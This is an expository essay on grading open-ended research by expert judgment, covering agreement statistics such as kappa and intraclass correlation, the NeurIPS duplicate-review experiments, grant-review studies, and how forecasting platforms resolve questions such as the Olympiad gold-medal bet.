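# Expert judgment in grading open-ended AI research

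## What grading by judgment involves and how agreement is measured

Grading by judgment means having people, or AI systems in their place, assess research that has no answer key. The mark given to a conjecture, a research proposal or a full paper depends partly on who reads it, whereas everyone who grades a multiple-choice exam with the key should arrive at the same mark. Journals and conferences have long relied on this kind of grading. AI developers and outside evaluators now use it too, because they want to score the proofs, research plans and whole papers that AI systems produce.

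Suppose two experts review a research paper written by an AI system in their field. One accepts it, finding the experiment sound and the question fresh, while the other rejects it, finding the result small and unsurprising. Neither can point to a mistake in the other's reading. The organizers of the test have promised to report the share of the system's papers that reach publishable standard, so they must score this one as a 1, a 0 or something in between. Such splits are also common when people review human work. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees of a large machine-learning conference reviewed the same papers and often disagreed.

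Both experts here are graders. A grader is any human or AI that assigns a score or verdict to a piece of research. The resolver is whoever makes the final ruling, such as an editorial board or a prize committee.

### What graders can check and what they have to judge

Some of the paper's claims have a ground truth, a correct answer that someone can establish independently of the graders' opinions. A step in a proof either follows from the earlier steps or does not, and a computer can check this if the proof is in a formal language. A second team can rerun the code to check whether it reproduces the reported figure. No comparable procedure exists for deciding whether the paper is important or its line of work is promising.

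In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took ten criteria from thirteen sets of review guidelines, mostly from computer-science venues, and sorted them by how much ground truth a reviewer has when deciding. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable, since a reader can see from the manuscript that something is missing. They put soundness, adequacy of method, coverage of the literature, reproducibility and ethics in a middle class, where reviewers have only some of the evidence. They hold that no reliable ground truth exists at decision time for novelty, significance, fit to the venue and clarity.

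The classification depends on the evidence available at one moment, so it groups together criteria that lack an answer for different reasons. A hidden error in a proof exists whether or not anyone finds it, and more hours of reading make finding it more likely. A paper's influence will become visible in ten years, which is too late for the grader. The question of what counts as a non-trivial advance may never have an answer, because it depends on how researchers see their field. Novelty is partly a matter of record, since a grader can check whether an earlier paper contains the same theorem, but whether the difference from that paper is large enough is a matter of opinion.

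### Where discretion enters

Discretion is a grader's or resolver's freedom to reach different verdicts that all fit the written criteria. It enters at five points between the finished work and the published score: writing the criteria, choosing the graders, placing borderline work, settling disagreements, and turning the verdicts into a headline count.

Whoever writes the criteria decides what the score measures. "Publishable" may mean fit for a leading conference or fit for a workshop, and the same paper can meet one standard but not the other. The criteria often come as a rubric, a written list with scales or yes/no items. Even a detailed rubric usually doesn't specify how to combine the items. Wang and colleagues found that peer review has no standard rule for getting from the criteria to a reviewer's recommendation, or from the recommendations to the final decision.

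The choice of graders matters because graders weigh the same criteria differently. Two readers can give a paper the same high marks for rigor and low marks for novelty, yet one rates it well overall and the other rates it badly. Researchers call this commensuration bias. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) measures it by fitting one function to all the reviews in a set. The function predicts an overall rating from the criterion scores, using the community's average weighting. The bias of a single review is the absolute difference between its actual overall rating and the predicted one. Conference chairs have used large values as a warning to watch a review more closely, though an unusual weighting is not necessarily a worse one.

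Graders of borderline work have to decide cases that the rubric's writers did not foresee. For example, a proof may have a gap that a specialist could repair in an afternoon, or a paper may establish its main claim but get a secondary one wrong. Graders can use the rubric to justify either passing or failing such work.

When graders disagree, the pass rate can depend heavily on the rule used to combine their votes. For example, two graders might each pass 30 of 100 papers, with 18 papers passed by both. The pass rate is then 18% if a paper needs both votes, 42% if it needs only one, and 30% if each split counts as half a pass. Discussion or a third reader could produce a different rate, and in a discussion the first opinion may anchor the ones that follow.

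Even when every verdict is fixed, the reported success rate depends on counting choices that the percentage alone doesn't reveal. If an AI system wrote 100 papers, its developers submitted the ten they liked best, and three of those passed, the success rate is 30% of submissions or 3% of papers written. The rate also depends on whether "accept after revision" counts as a success or a failure.

### Why graders disagree

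Graders disagree about the same work for three reasons. One grader may have made an error by misreading the paper or not knowing a relevant result. A grader may also be inconsistent, and would have graded the work differently on another day. Or the graders may have different values or expectations. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes some reviewers who put novelty first and others who put rigor first.

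Information can correct grading errors. Graders with the right expertise or more time make fewer mistakes, and if one grader has overlooked a lemma, another can point it out in discussion. Once both have seen it, the disagreement should end.

Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who studied errors of judgment, called inconsistency in judgment noise. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* retells his example of a fingerprint analyst who looks at the same print twice, with no new information, and calls it a match once and inconclusive the other time. If the analyst had changed the verdict after hearing about the ballistics evidence, that would be bias, a push in a definite direction. Arguing with the analyst can't correct noise, because no mistaken reason causes it. A second reading, or several readers, can average it out.

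Neither remedy removes disagreements that come from different values. Two referees who read a paper correctly and would each give the same ruling next month can still disagree about whether a careful replication deserves a place at a leading conference. An organizer can make graders agree by writing one answer into the rubric, but then the organizer has decided the question for them. The organizer can instead publish separate scores for rigor and novelty and let readers weight them.

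It is hard to tell the three apart from a table of scores. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarizes how Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide noise by where it shows up. Level noise occurs when one judge is harsher on average than another, pattern noise when judges respond differently to particular cases, and occasion noise when the same judge's judgments vary from one occasion to another. Occasion noise is the same as inconsistency. Identifying level or pattern noise doesn't reveal its cause, since a grader may be harsh because of high standards or because they don't know what the field regards as normal.

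Research on data labeling has gone further, because machine learning depends on labels from people who disagree. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for genuine disagreement, including cases where two or more views are plausible. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test to separate this variation from error. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 sentence pairs, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names and marked which made sense. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it rejected all their own reasons for it. Removing these labels raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of the kappa statistic described below, and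 pairs still had more than one label on average. However, an annotator who rejects an old label may have spotted a mistake or may simply be in a different mood, and the test cannot distinguish the two.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the sources of disagreement a mathematical form. In the simplest version, the label that a person gives to an item on one occasion is

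observed label = μ + β + ρ + σ

where μ is the true value of the item, β the error that comes from the item's own difficulty, ρ the person's stable tendency and σ the fluctuation of that occasion. For tasks where several readings are defensible, Chew and colleagues replace the single μ with a personal truth, μ + δ, where δ is the stable difference in how that person interprets that item. They also propose a way to find out which version fits. The raters judge one another's labels, and a statistical model splits the variation in approval. If most of it comes from the items, some items are hard for everybody and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If most comes from the raters, or from pairs who regularly approve each other's reasoning, the group contains several standards. The demonstration used the same sentence pairs, which are a long way from research papers, but an organizer could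 run the same analysis on referees willing to read each other's reports.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the number of works on which two graders give the same verdict, divided by the number of works. For the two graders above, the full count is:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| A fails | 12 | 58 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

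They agree on 18 + 58 = 76 papers, or 76%. That figure flatters them, because most papers fail and two graders who handed out failures at random would often coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each grader passed 30% of papers at random, both would pass a given paper with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and both would fail it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so chance agreement is 58%. (It is a coincidence that both graders also failed 58 papers.) Kappa is (0.76 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.43. At this level of agreement, B failed 12 of the 30 papers that A passed, as the table shows.

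A kappa of 0.43 is moderate on the scale suggested by Jacob Cohen, who introduced the statistic in 1960 and used that label for values from 0.41 to 0.60. McHugh, writing for medical researchers, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. Kappa is also hard to interpret when one verdict is rare. If two graders each pass 5 papers out of 100, and only 2 of those papers are the same, they agree on 94% of the papers, but kappa is about 0.37. McHugh cites a similar laboratory comparison, with 94.2% agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and points out that kappa's correction for chance assumes that graders guess on every item, which trained graders do not. McHugh recommends calculating both percent agreement and kappa.

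Neither figure measures correctness. McHugh treats 80% agreement as a sign that 20% of the data are wrong, but that inference holds only if a right answer exists and graders who agree have found it. Cohen warned, in a passage McHugh quotes, that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

For scores on a scale, such as 1 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from the works themselves. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variance of the scores into a part W from differences between the works, a part G from some graders being harsher than others, and a remainder E, which holds the graders' particular reactions to particular works together with random error. For one grader's score,

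ICC for absolute agreement = W / (W + G + E)

ICC for consistency = W / (W + E)

With W = 3, G = 2 and E = 5, the agreement version is 0.30 and the consistency version is 0.375. The consistency version leaves out G because a uniformly harsh grader still ranks the works in the same order. Ranking is enough to decide a contest, but not to apply a fixed pass mark. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, take a consistency value higher than the agreement value as the sign of a systematic difference between graders.

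A published ICC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version it is. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that the choice of coefficient can move the same data from "poor" to "almost perfect". Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, call values under 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. They add that a value may be low because the works differ little. If the papers in the example were closer in quality, so that W fell from 3 to 1, the agreement ICC would drop from 0.30 to about 0.13 with no change in the graders.

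Test-retest reliability is how closely one grader's scores for the same works match on two occasions. (Koo and Li call it intra-rater reliability when a person does the scoring.) The calculation is an ICC with occasions in place of graders:

test-retest reliability = P / (P + O)

Here P is the variance between works in the grader's settled opinion, and O is the variance between repeated readings of one work. Suppose that of the remainder E = 5 above, 3 units are reactions that a grader would repeat next month and 2 are reactions that would not last. Then P is 3 + 3 = 6 and O is 2, so test-retest reliability is 6/8 = 0.75, while consistency between graders stays at 0.375. Each grader's opinions are stable but differ from the other graders' opinions, so having them reread the papers would gain little. The readings need to be far enough apart for graders to forget their first scores, because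 a grader who remembers a score will tend to repeat it.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Organizers often respond to disagreement by adding graders. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the gain. If one grader's score has reliability r, the average of k graders has reliability

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the ICC, because averaging k independent graders divides the error variance by k. With 3 units of variance from the works and 7 from everything else, r is 0.3, and three graders give 3 / (3 + 7/3), or about 0.56. Five graders give 0.68, and it takes ten to reach 0.8. A starting value of 0.3 is realistic for research. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal refereeing and found a mean of 0.34 for ICC-type coefficients and 0.17 for kappa. At that level, when a journal consults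 the usual two or three referees, much of the outcome depends on which referees it chooses.

The formula assumes that graders' errors are independent. In the notation of Chew and colleagues, averaging over graders reduces σ, and it reduces ρ to the extent that harsh and lenient graders offset one another. It does not change β, which belongs to the item and affects every grader's score equally. If all the graders give two extra points for fluent prose, the average of a thousand graders' scores is still two points too high for a fluent paper.

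Shared error also raises the measured reliability. Suppose 1.4 of the 7 units of error variance are common to all graders and unrelated to quality. The ICC counts this part as real differences between the works, so it rises from 0.30 to 0.44, and the Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.89 for ten graders. But only about 60% of the variance in the ten-grader average reflects quality, and adding more graders could raise that to 68% at most.

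Panels of AI judges use language models to grade in place of experts or beside them. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that criticisms from two different AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of cases, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Overlap may mean that both reviewers noticed the same real flaw, but it also means that three models provide less information than three independent readers. Organizers can check for shared bias better with a different kind of grader, or with works whose flaws they already know, than with more AI judges.

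When graders differ in their values, averaging enough of their scores gives a stable mean, but that mean reflects the mix of values in the pool from which the organizers drew them. If half the pool prizes novelty and half prizes rigor, a bold and careless paper gets a middling score that few of the graders would have given it. A pool with a different balance would give the paper an equally stable but different score.

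## The NeurIPS experiments, in which two committees reviewed the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS had two separate committees each put the same papers, about a tenth of submissions, through the full review process. The experiments compared the committees' final decisions, whereas most studies of peer review compare the scores of individual referees. They therefore measure how much a paper's acceptance depends on which committee reviews it.

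### How the conference decides

Computer scientists usually publish their work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do in other fields. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the process they ran as program chairs of NeurIPS in 2021. More than 8,000 reviewers read 9,122 submissions without knowing who wrote them. Each reviewer wrote a report and gave an overall rating from 1 to 10. The authors replied, and the reviewers discussed the paper. One of 708 area chairs then recommended rejecting the paper or accepting it as a poster, a spotlight or an oral presentation. The 95 senior area chairs compared decisions and discussed borderline papers. The four program chairs were the resolvers, since they made the final decisions. They accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%, including 260 spotlights and 55 orals.

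The rules leave reviewers and area chairs a lot of discretion. A rating of 6 means "marginally above the acceptance threshold" and an 8 means the top half of accepted papers, so a reviewer has to guess where the threshold will fall. No formula turns the ratings into a decision. Area chairs can also mark a decision as one their seniors may bump up or down.

### The design of the two experiments

In 2014, program chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random for two committees to review, as they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the field. Each committee gave a paper an area chair and at least three reviewers. The reviewers did not know which papers were duplicates, but the area chairs did and may have treated those papers more kindly.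 Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

In 2021 the chairs formed a separate pair of committees for each duplicated paper. They recruited two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, divided them at random between two copies of the paper, and assigned the copies to different senior area chairs. Nobody on either committee knew about the duplication. When authors first saw their reviews, 882 duplicated papers were still under consideration.

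The conference accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended accepting it, unless, in 2021, the other had found a fatal flaw. This rule added 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The 2021 chairs rejected four papers for fatal flaws, and in two more cases the committees could not agree on whether a flaw was fatal.

Authors had to know about the experiment, because they had two sets of reviews to answer. For 50 papers, they commented only on the copy with the higher scores. That could make the committees disagree, but the conference accepted only two of those papers, so the effect on the split decisions must be small. The committees accepted 22.7% of the copies in the experiment, compared with 25.8% of other papers, and weaker replies from authors may explain part of the gap.

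### How often the committees disagreed

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Decisions that differed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

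Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes had forecast that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence had forecast 20%. The finding that surprised the field was that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun its review. That estimate comes from few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence put the share of accepted papers that would survive a rerun in 2014 between 38% and 64%.

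The committees disagreed more over the top honors. In 2021 one set of committees chose 25 spotlights and the other chose 23, and each set rejected 13 of the other's spotlights. The two sets also flagged 23 and 22 papers for ethics review, with only three in common.

The 2021 disagreement rate of 23.0% depends on which papers are included and what counts as agreement. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews. Excluding those raises the rate to 26.6%. The rate falls to 16.0% if near misses count as agreement, such as when one committee rejected a paper and the other accepted it as a poster but its area chair was willing to see it rejected.

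All these figures need a comparison with chance. If two committees each accept a share p of papers at random, they disagree on a paper with probability

chance disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

For 2021, p is 0.227, so chance disagreement is 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 0.351. Beygelzimer and colleagues then calculate how far the real committees improved on this:

relative improvement = (chance disagreement − observed disagreement) / chance disagreement

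This gives (0.351 − 0.230) / 0.351 = 0.345, which they report as 35%. For 2014 they assume a 25% acceptance rate, so chance disagreement is 0.375 and the improvement is (0.375 − 0.259) / 0.375 = 0.31.

The relative improvement equals kappa, because agreement is one minus disagreement. The 2014 committees accepted slightly more than 25% of papers, and the exact counts give a kappa of 0.33, almost the same as in 2021. Both values are lower than the 0.43 for the two imaginary graders in the previous section.

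Submissions grew more than fivefold between the experiments, and many researchers believed review had become noisier. The results don't support that belief, though the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 conference, the organizers showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews for the 203 papers with split decisions. The chairs gave feedback on 99 of them. In 48% of responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or close prior work that the other had missed. Others arose because the committees disagreed about how much a contribution was worth. On 24 papers, the committees reached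 opposite conclusions even though each was unanimous.

Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of a reviewer's score other reviewers share. They wrote the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

score = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)

where f is the part common to all reviewers of the paper, b is the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, and e is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Fitting this to about 6,000 scores from 2014, they estimated variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for e. After a correction for harshness, the shared and individual parts are almost equal, which is why they describe half of the variation as subjective. That is a broad label, since e includes mistakes and passing moods as well as taste.

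The estimate that reviewers share half the variation in their scores may also be too high. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a correlation of 0.75 between the averages of two groups of three. The committees' average scores in 2014 correlated at only 0.55, with a standard error of 0.065. Cortes and Lawrence treat 0.55 as consistent with their model, but they compare it with the figure for single reviewers. Their own simulation of three-reviewer committees also overestimated agreement, predicting that about 63% of accepted papers would be accepted again, compared with the observed half. The 2021 committees' initial scores correlated at 0.575, which implies a single-reviewer reliability of 0.31 with three reviewers per paper or 0.25 with four. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) suggests that such gaps arise in a similar model partly because reviewers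 on the same committee move closer together during discussion, and the model treats their consensus as a property of the paper.

In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break the 2021 reviews of the duplicated papers into separate claims. Only 34% of claims also appeared in the other committee's reviews. They estimate that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that a long series of reviewers would eventually raise. A language model also judged that the final versions of the papers clearly refuted 18% of the criticisms that could be checked against the text, though some of these may have been fair criticisms of the version the reviewers read.

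These findings suggest that committees often disagree because they notice different things, and that better procedures can partly correct this. Liu and colleagues built a checklist of common, verifiable criticisms and tried it with 20 people. The error in the participants' ranking of papers, measured against the NeurIPS 2021 ranking, fell from 0.48 to 0.22. However, the NeurIPS ranking is the opinion of the 2021 reviewers, and a shared checklist can give every reviewer the same bias.

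Better information about papers may not eliminate disagreement over their merit, since even co-authors disagree about their own work. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey at the same conference that asked people with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution. When two co-authors both put their joint papers in a strict order, they disagreed on 32% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about as often, in 34% of the pairs where it accepted one paper and rejected the other.

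Co-authors know their papers as well as anyone, so they are unlikely to disagree because one of them missed a lemma. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to rank papers objectively. But authors may also favor the papers they led, and many of the pairs may have been close in quality. Authors submitted only about a third of the requested rankings. They also overestimated their papers' chances of acceptance. Their median estimate was 70%, although the survey had told them that the recent rate was about 21%.

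### Journals and grant agencies

Machine learning is not unusual in how little its reviewers agree. The average kappa of 0.17 that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals is not directly comparable to NeurIPS's 0.34, because it measures agreement between individual referees rather than whole committees. Their ICC for a single journal referee, 0.34, is close to the 0.25 to 0.31 implied by the NeurIPS committees' scores. The journal figure may be too high, since studies of more manuscripts reported lower agreement, and a version of the analysis that gave large studies more weight put the average at 0.23.

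Grant reviewing gives similar numbers. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The ICC for a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Averaging the usual number of reviewers raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65, and by the Spearman-Brown formula a funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in how far each score fell from its application's average, so replacing a few eccentric reviewers would achieve little. Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members.

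In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Their result was much starker. They found no agreement at all, and the outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reviewers were consistent in their own scoring but differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

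The zero needs a qualification, because the NIH had funded all 25 applications, some at once and some after revision, and reliability falls when the works differ little, as the previous section explained. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications that included unsuccessful ones, a single reviewer's reliability was 0.34. Pier and colleagues therefore showed only that reviewers couldn't rank a group of good proposals, which doesn't establish that grant review as a whole is arbitrary.

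Discussion within a panel does not reliably bring its decisions closer to another panel's, even when its members reach a consensus. Earlier work by the same group, described by UW–Madison, found that discussion after the first scores increased the differences between groups of reviewers.

Some studies report better agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowship and training proposals, both in their independent scores and after they met. Funders differ so much in the number of reviewers, the criteria and the statistics used that it is hard to say why agreement was higher.

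### Evidence since 2021

No conference appears to have repeated the experiment at full scale. In October 2026, Huang called the 2014 and 2021 results the only direct measurements of how often a second committee would change a decision. A repeat would require a lot of extra reviewing, as the 2021 experiment added about 10% to the conference's reviewing work.

Huang instead used simulation to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Using 134,912 public reviews of papers submitted between 2017 and 2025, Huang separated the quality that a paper's reviewers agreed on from the noise in their individual scores. Huang then simulated two committees that drew new scores for the same paper and accepted or rejected it by a rule fitted to ICLR's past decisions. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. Huang found no robust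 trend in disagreement over those years, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

The estimate is probably a little low. When Huang tested the method against NeurIPS 2021, with four reviewers and without the withdrawn papers, it gave 21.9%, while the actual figure was 26.6%. Adding some randomness to the final decision raised the estimate to 25.7%.

Individual reviewers still agree only modestly. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences from 2017 to 2025, and found that independent reviewers put two papers in the same order 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Committees of language models disagree with one another less than the NeurIPS committees did, according to *APRES* (2026). But this doesn't show that their judgments are better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also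 agree if they both accepted the papers with the most references.

### Why a more selective conference is more arbitrary

Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes to work out what would have happened in 2021 with a higher or lower bar.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Decisions that differ | Accepted papers that the other committee rejects | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
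| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 8% |
| All except posters that could go down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 51% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus rejections that could go up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 35% |

As a conference becomes more selective, the two committees disagree on a smaller share of papers, but only because both reject nearly everything. The accepted papers become less predictable, partly because there is less overlap by chance. If two committees each accepted 3% of papers at random, a paper accepted by one would rarely be accepted by the other. Luck also plays a larger role near the top. A paper in the top 3% of one committee's list usually has merit and also drew reviewers who liked it. A second committee will probably see the same merit, but the paper is unlikely to be as lucky with its reviewers again.

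A simple model gives an estimate of how much of the pattern this explains. It assumes that the two committees' opinions follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.56, the value that reproduces the 99 joint acceptances. In this model, the improvement over chance drops from 35% to about 32% at an acceptance rate of 16%, and to 21% for orals and spotlights. The actual figures were lower, at 25% and 8%. The committees may therefore have been especially inconsistent about the best papers, perhaps because the choice of orals and spotlights also depends on factors such as broad interest. But the evidence is thin, since the model predicts only about six papers that both committees would choose as orals or spotlights, and the actual number was three.

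### Whether review catches weak papers better than it ranks good ones

Cortes and Lawrence defend peer review more narrowly, concluding that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. At first sight, the experiments strongly support them, since in 2021 a second committee would have reversed 51% of acceptances but only 15% of rejections.

That contrast arises because both percentages count the same 203 split decisions, but there were over three times as many rejections as acceptances to divide them among. Committees choosing at random would reverse 77% of acceptances and 23% of rejections, and the real committees reversed 35% fewer of each. The same caution applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, where pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33%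 to 35% of the best. The gap between reviewers' scores was nevertheless larger for the poorer applications, which also covered a wider range of the scale.

Citations are a better test because they come from outside the review process. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' quality scores with the logarithm of each paper's citations. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of which had appeared in other venues, and found a correlation of 0.22. Reviewers' scores were thus somewhat related to later influence among the rejected papers, but almost unrelated to it among the accepted ones.

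Some of that difference is also statistical, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation. If scores tracked citations equally well at every level and the conference accepted the top quarter by score, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed correlation was 0.05, about two standard errors lower, which favors Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion but doesn't settle it. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, and reviewers missed some influential work, including a rejected paper that later collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

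The sample of 2,076 NIH applications shows a similar pattern. Among the best-scoring applications, estimated reliability stays at zero until the group includes about 69% of the sample. Among the worst-scoring, it begins to rise once the group includes about 45%. Reviewers seldom gave the worst scores, though, so the difference may partly reflect how they used the scale. In medicine, however, *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* found that reviewers agreed substantially on acceptance but not on rejection.

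In UW–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues recommend that funders eliminate the weaker proposals and choose among the rest by lottery, because good work is difficult to rank. The NeurIPS results support a lottery most strongly for honors such as spotlights, where the committees did little better than chance. At the ordinary acceptance threshold, committees beat random selection by about a third, and a lottery among the plausible papers would lose part of that advantage.

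## Forecasting questions that need a ruling

Forecasting platforms ask people to predict events, then pay or score them once the outcome is known. Many of the questions are about AI, such as whether a system will reach a certain level in mathematics by a given date, and somebody has to rule on whether it did. The question's writer has to set the criteria months or years in advance, before anyone knows what form the achievement will take, whereas a conference committee applies its criteria to a paper it can read.

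People trade contracts for real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, two large platforms. *It's Not on the House*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe to the risks of ambiguous wording, explains that a contract typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents therefore implies a probability of about 70%. Manifold works similarly but mainly uses play money, called mana. Metaculus has no trading; forecasters state probabilities, and the platform scores their accuracy.

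### How a question is built

Several forecasting questions about AI concern the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants get four and a half hours to solve three problems worth seven points each. In the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader recommended a more tightly worded competing question, which has the usual four parts.

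Its headline was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 IMO. The resolution criteria, which define what counts as a yes, required a gold-medal score on that year's problems, reported by reliable publications within a month of the contest. The fine print covered doubts the writer could foresee. The AI had to keep to the human time limits, without Internet access and without having seen the problems before. It could use any amount of computing power in that time and write its proofs in ordinary or formal language. The fourth part is the resolver, who on Manifold is normally the question's writer.

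Even these careful rules did not specify who had to grade the proofs, and who graded them turned out to be the main difference between the two claims of a gold medal in July 2025.

### Who settles the doubtful cases

On Metaculus, only staff can resolve public questions. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and staff are supposed to follow the written text wherever possible, since forecasters who read it differently would be predicting different things. Staff can also leave a question unscored by resolving it as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. For example, an IMO question might be ambiguous if a lab claimed gold but never disclosed how long its system ran. Staff would probably annul it if the organizers canceled the contest.

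Metaculus staff normally gain nothing from whether a question resolves yes or no, but they have to defend their rulings to the forecasters who lose points. This gives them a reason to read the question literally, even when the literal reading misses what its author wanted to know. It also makes annulment attractive, because annulling a question lowers nobody's score, though it wastes the forecasters' work.

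On Manifold, a question's creator knows what it was meant to capture and can rule according to that intent. Creators want traders to trust their next question, which encourages them to rule fairly. But they can also hold positions in their own markets, and traders have to predict one person's opinion as well as the event.

Polymarket uses UMA, a blockchain system, to settle questions. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, money they lose if the answer proves wrong. Others then have a limited time to dispute it by posting their own bond. If nobody does, the answer stands. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's tokens vote, and those who commit more tokens get more weight. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, and those on the losing side pay a penalty.

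The bonds discourage careless proposals and frivolous disputes, but the vote rewards people for predicting how the other voters will decide. The truth is the obvious choice when the facts are clear, but unclear wording gives voters a reason to choose whichever reading they expect the largest holders to favor. Some voters may also have money on the market themselves.

### The bet on an Olympiad gold medal

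In November 2021, two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, were arguing about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, and they looked for a near-term event on which their predictions differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of a contest.

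Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given the event twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky made slightly different predictions. Christiano's followed the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems. Yudkowsky noticed that the Grand Challenge required entrants to release their AI as open source before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer no even if the technology existed, and predicted only that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. A system built in the autumn of 2025 might therefore count under his wording.

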